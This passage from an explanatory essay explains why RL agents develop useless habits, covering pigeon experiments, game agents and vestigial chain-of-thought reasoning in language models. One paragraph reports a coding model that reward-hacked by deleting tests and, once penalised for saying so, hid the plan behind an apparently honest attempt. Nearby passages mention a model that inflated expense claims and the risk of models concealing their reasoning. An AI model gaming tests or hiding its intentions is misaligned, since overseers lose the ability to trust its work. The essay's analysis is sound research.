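Steele (2019) notes that Skinner's report leaves out many details of his method. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated his experiment and kept much fuller records. They gave four birds free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, and an observer recorded what each bird did in each second between feedings.

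Just after eating, different birds did different things, such as turning in circles, flapping their wings or moving along the wall. But just before the next feeding, all four eventually pecked at the wall that held the food opening. If each bird had settled by chance on one of five equally likely habits, all four would have ended up with the same one in only 1 case out of 125.

Agreement between birds does not by itself rule out chance, because a movement that all birds make often from the start is more likely to coincide with food. The early sessions are better evidence against chance. At first, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and this was the action that most often coincided with food. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth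 sessions, having never pecked before.

Staddon and Simmelhag point out that pigeons naturally peck in response to food. Regular feeding may therefore make them peck in anticipation of the next meal, without any accidental reward. They do not think this explains every case, partly because some birds keep other habits for a long time.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested the chance explanation more directly, with free food every 15 seconds:

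- **Free food alone.** Four birds that had already been through a different kind of training behaved almost identically from the first two sessions. They bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped their breasts against the wall that held the hopper, but did not peck it.
- **A head start.** The researchers first trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched to free food. These habits were already common, so they should often have coincided with food and persisted. They faded quickly, and all four birds took up the usual movements along the wall. The observer did not know which bird had learned which habit.
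- **A second start.** After 12 sessions without food, four birds went back to the same kinds of movement when the food returned, unlike Skinner's bird.
- **A penalty.** When the researchers withheld food from birds that stayed near the hopper, all four new birds still developed the wall movements at first, and one kept them.

Timberlake and Lucas conclude that frequent feeding sets off movements that pigeons already use when they look for food. They also saw most of the habits Skinner described, but as parts of one shared pattern.

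Rewards still had some effect in these experiments. The penalty reduced the wall movements in three of the four birds, and the early training still showed in how the birds moved. There is also some evidence for Skinner's view. FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a 1970 experiment in which Neuringer rewarded untrained pigeons for their first three pecks at a key. Free food at irregular intervals then kept them pecking. Another team reproduced this in 1989. Three coincidences could therefore be enough to start a habit, but feeding can bring out pecking anyway. The result would be more convincing if the movement had nothing to do with food.

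The main habits developed in the same direction in most birds, so they look more like systematic bias than chance drift. Chance may have influenced details that varied between birds, such as where on the wall a bird pecked.

### A game agent that waits in a corner

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes something similar in a video game called Invest. The player collects coins and can hand some of them to one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. The red and blue bankers offer larger profits but take 60 and 90 steps. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible.

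The researchers trained five agents from different random seeds with A2C, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic. All five collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to the far right and waited in a corner until the banker returned. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom one. The trip to the corner does not affect the payout, but it lowers the score because the agent could reinvest sooner by waiting next to the banker.

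Bontrager and colleagues assume that the agents happened to wander off after investing, received the payout while standing in a corner, and came to associate the corner with the payout. They compare this with Skinner's pigeons. Chance explains the choice between the top and bottom corners well, since that varied between runs, but it is a weaker explanation for the trip itself, which all five agents made.

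The researchers also noticed that the time needed to reach the corner matched the delay before the reward. They suggest that crossing the board let the agent predict when the reward would arrive. If so, the trip could be useful to a network that has no better way to measure time. The agents also learned early in training to avoid the bankers, because investing reduces the score at first, and running away from them may be left over from that.

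Bontrager and colleagues measured the agents' scores, which averaged 69.6 points in Invest, but they observed the trip to the corner only in videos. They did not hold an agent next to the banker to see whether it would still reinvest at the right time, which would show whether the agent needs the trip.

### Skaters who share one reward

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers trained computer players for a skating game. They gave every player on a team the same reward when the team scored or passed a checkpoint, and usually a penalty when the other team did. A player therefore got credit for goals it had no part in, like Alice on Megan's soccer team. The developers increased the batch size to prevent superstition, which is the right remedy for chance drift, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

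Iskander and colleagues also used action masking, which stops an agent from choosing actions that are impossible at that moment. Without masking, a player who doesn't have the ball could still choose "throw", which would do nothing and so be exactly outcome-irrelevant. They call masking "imperative to overcoming superstition". Before they added it, training was unstable, and agents trained with penalties ended up doing nothing.

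In these practical reports, the developers don't give the batch sizes, count superstitious actions or compare agents trained with small and large batches. They also don't say whether the agents that did nothing appeared in every run, so the cause could be chance or something systematic.

Another of their observations shows how a habit that looks useless can come from the reward. In earlier versions, teammates skated together throughout the match. The developers suspected the cause was a rule that gave extra speed to anyone skating in another player's wake. They weakened the rule, and newer agents rarely skated together. Other things may have changed between versions, but removing a suspected benefit and training again is a useful way to check whether a habit depends on it.

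### Reasoning left over from earlier training

Language models trained with reinforcement learning often reason at length before they answer, and some of that text seems to do nothing. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that much of this text is left over from training, like a vestigial organ.

His main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and earns a reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by luck, and the reward reinforces whatever reasoning came before the answer, even if it never mentioned nationality. The model later learns to apply the rule directly when it answers, but it keeps writing the reasoning because nothing in the reward discourages it.

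The first part of this explanation is incomplete, because reasoning that has no effect also appears before wrong answers, so its credit cancels on average. But the post also describes how reasoning can gain credit systematically. Andy Arditi and colleagues, who built the loan experiment, tried different hidden rules. When the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, mentioning income was initially correlated with correct answers, because a model that brings up a high income tends to approve the loan. When the rule was reversed, mentioning income was correlated with wrong answers. Training tended to make a model mention the relevant fact more often when doing so was initially correlated with correct answers, and less often when it was correlated with wrong ones.

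This pattern is not due to chance. For a given application, the model samples its words at random from its own probabilities, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. So if a phrase goes with higher reward over many attempts at the same application, the phrase, or something the model wrote before it, must have affected the answer. Once the answer no longer depends on the phrase, the credit it receives falls to zero on average. By then the phrase may be so common that updates to its probability are small, so it can persist for a long time.

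Arditi tested whether the trained model still needed its reasoning. With reasoning, 99.5 percent of its answers followed the hidden rule. This fell to 73.6 percent when he forced it to answer immediately, or 81.3 percent if the instructions also stopped asking for reasoning. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial.

The model's accuracy may still depend partly on the reasoning text. If a random guess would be right half the time, the model without reasoning kept only about 48 or 63 percent of its advantage over guessing. Replacing the reasoning with a passage written for another application would be a better test, because the model would still see the kind of text it is used to. A commenter on the post ran a similar test with a model that earned more reward for claiming larger expenses but lost reward if it openly planned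 to lie. The model still inflated its claims when the reasoning was scrambled or deleted.

Biddulph also discusses an OpenAI programming model that could earn its reward by deleting the tests. Without any check on its reasoning, the model briefly stated this plan and carried it out. When training penalised it for mentioning the plan, it wrote a long, apparently honest attempt at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. He suggests that the long attempt is left over from a time when the model tried to solve the problem. Asked why only the penalised model kept making such attempts, he gave another reason and added that the two runs may have differed by chance.

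### Would a length penalty remove it?

Another commenter doubted that vestigial text would survive if training penalised length, and Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably fix the problem. The penalty works by giving useless text a negative average credit. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a useless paragraph of 100 tokens reduces the reward by 0.01, and training discourages it as strongly as if it lowered the success rate by one percentage point.

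The penalty would also remove useful text, such as a paragraph of that length that raises the success rate by half a point. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on LessWrong, Qwen3-4B took shortcuts more often after training with a length penalty, though no critically bad side effects appeared in the experiments. Biddulph warns that a model under pressure to be brief might also learn to hide its reasoning in fewer words.

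### Which training pressures produce strange text

Some reasoning text is unreadable as well as unnecessary, with random words from other languages or fragments of code. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from a research mentoring programme in autumn 2025, investigated which features of training cause this. The team used GRPO to train two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

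| Training pressure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature of 1.5 plus a bonus for entropy | Strange tokens became more common while accuracy on school mathematics held steady or rose |
| Lower temperature, or no bonus | Little or no strange text on the same problems |
| Reward for moving away from the original model | Long runs of repeated characters, often after correct reasoning |
| Same reward with a sampling temperature of 0.3 | Text often stayed readable |
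| Reward for matching a target length | Shorter or padded text, but no useful unreadable reasoning |

A higher sampling temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often. A temperature of 1.5 also produced strange text without the bonus when the team trained for longer on more problems.

Strictly speaking, much of this text does affect the outcome. A bonus for entropy or for moving away from the original model rewards unlikely words directly, so training pushes towards them systematically. Under the length reward, a model trained to write exactly 50 tokens mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to hit the target.

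Several of the same strange tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs with different random seeds. Luck would rarely pick the same tokens twice if all the many thousands available started out equally likely, but every run started from the same model, and some odd tokens may have been more likely than others from the beginning. Rises in probability are also easier to notice than falls. If a token starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a rise to 1 in 100 is obvious, but a fall to 1 in a million is invisible. To tell chance from bias, we would also need to know how often each token's probability fell.

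### Does the strange text do anything?

The team saw no sign that the strange tokens helped. The readable reasoning around them was always enough to reach the answer. The researchers did not test this rigorously. As a better experiment, they suggest training the original model on the outputs with and without the strange parts and comparing the results.

An earlier experiment that they cite suggests the opposite. It tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions. Of the ten reasoning models, all except the Claude models sometimes wrote unreadable reasoning, though their final answers were always readable. The experimenter then made one model, QwQ, answer using only its reasoning up to the point where it became unreadable. The number of wrong answers rose by 36 percent.

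This is evidence that the unreadable text is not irrelevant, but it is not conclusive. The cut also removed everything that came later, including any readable steps, and it put the model in an unfamiliar situation. Cutting readable reasoning at the same point would show how much of the damage comes from losing the strange text itself. Among 100 answers to each question, the correlation between the readability of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer was only about 0.06. Strange text may therefore be of some use to the model without being better than ordinary text.

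Other experiments removed readable but repetitive text. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues) detected useless repetition in the reasoning, cut it off and had the model continue, with minimal loss of quality. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues) stopped models from writing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". This shortened the reasoning by up to 27 to 51 percent in five model families without making the models less useful. However, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help* (Wang and Reid, 2026) concludes that the content of reasoning matters, not its length, so we should not expect all reasoning text to be removable.

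### Habits that spread through shared weights

A useless habit can also grow because it shares weights with a useful one. Suppose writing a notes file raises the success rate by ten percentage points on hard bugs and does nothing on easy ones. On easy bugs, the average credit for writing it is zero. But the network uses the same weights for all bugs, so an update that makes notes more likely on hard bugs usually makes them more likely on easy bugs too.

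In general, if an update comes from situation A, then to a first approximation the logit in situation B changes by

learning rate × credit in A × (gradient of the logit in A · gradient of the logit in B)

where the dot measures how far the two logits depend on the same weights in the same direction. If they share no weights, the product is zero and nothing spreads.

For example, suppose the logit for writing notes is the sum of a weight shared by all bugs and an equally strong weight specific to each kind of bug. Both logits start at zero, so the agent writes notes half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one rollout of each kind per update, the average update raises the logit to about 1.6 on hard bugs and 0.8 on easy bugs after 400 updates, so the agent writes notes on about 83 percent of hard bugs and 69 percent of easy ones. Training on easy bugs doesn't reverse the habit on average,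 because writing notes there earns zero average credit at any probability. The habit is useless on easy bugs, but it would appear there in most training runs, so it is systematic bias.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that models write more and more unnecessary reasoning on trivial questions during training, which fits this explanation. If a model solves a trivial question every time, all its rollouts get the same reward and GRPO makes no update from them. The extra reasoning must then come from updates on other questions, where longer reasoning may help. The fit isn't perfect, because models sometimes fail even trivial questions, and a longer answer might prevent a few of those failures.

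### Removing the habit

The table shows what each explanation predicts when someone removes the habit from the finished agent, trains again with new random seeds, or uses larger batches. Further experiments are needed to distinguish a habit that helped earlier in training from one that shares weights with something useful, because these three tests cannot.

| Why the habit exists | Success rate after removal | Direction in new training runs | Larger batches |
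|---|---|---|---|
| It helps | Falls | Mostly the same | Habit still grows |
| It helped earlier in training | No change | Mostly the same | Habit still grows |
| It shares weights with something useful | No change | Mostly the same | Habit still grows |
| The algorithm or a bonus favours it | Usually no change | Mostly the same | Habit still grows |
| Chance drift | No change | Varies | Less movement |

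Removing a habit shows whether it helps. To test the notes file, an engineer could block the command that creates it and compare success rates. The engineer could also let the agent write the file but hide the text from its later context, or replace the text with notes from another task. If blocking the file lowers the success rate but replacing the notes does not, the agent probably depends on the familiar sequence of steps and not on the content.

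A removal test needs many rollouts to find a small effect. At a success rate of one half, detecting a difference of one percentage point at two standard errors takes about 20,000 rollouts with the habit and 20,000 without. A large training run uses far more rollouts, so it can steadily favour a habit whose benefit is too small for the test to find.

Testing only the finished agent also cannot show whether a habit used to help, so an engineer could repeat the test on checkpoints saved during training. If removing the habit lowered the success rate early in training but not at the end, the habit is probably vestigial. To check whether the habit spread through shared weights, the engineer could retrain without the tasks on which it helps and see whether it still grows on the others.

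### Repeating the run

The most direct test for chance is to train again with new seeds. If a habit drifts by chance, its logit should end up higher in about half of the runs. The probability that chance alone would raise it in all of five new runs is about 1 in 32. The original run should not count, because someone chose the habit for study after seeing it grow there.

Measuring the habit's probability in a fixed set of situations is better than counting how often it occurs, especially for rare habits, whose decline would otherwise go unnoticed. The new runs should also start with the habit at different levels, as Timberlake and Lucas did when they taught pigeons to turn before the free food began. Chance drift changes the habit's level randomly from its starting point, while a strong systematic push moves it in the same direction in all the runs.

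Repeating training with new seeds does not show which systematic cause produced a habit. All five game agents ran to the side of the board, which suggests a cause other than luck, but does not show whether the trip served as a clock or was left over from avoiding the bankers. A mismatched sampler could also make a habit recur, as explained earlier.

### Enlarging the batch

Larger batches reduce chance drift but leave a systematic effect unchanged. Suppose that a habit's logit rises by 0.5 on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. The standard error of the average is about 0.25, so the average is only about two standard errors from zero and could be luck. With four times as many rollouts per update, the same learning rate and the same number of updates, the standard deviation should fall to about 0.4. If the average over ten runs stays near 0.5, it will be about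 four standard errors from zero, and the habit probably has a systematic cause. If the average shrinks towards zero, chance is the better explanation.

This comparison assumes plain gradient steps. With Adam, a weight that receives only noise moves about as far per update at any batch size, so a habit that doesn't shrink with larger batches could still be due to chance. The engineer would then have to rely on whether the habit changes in the same direction across seeds.
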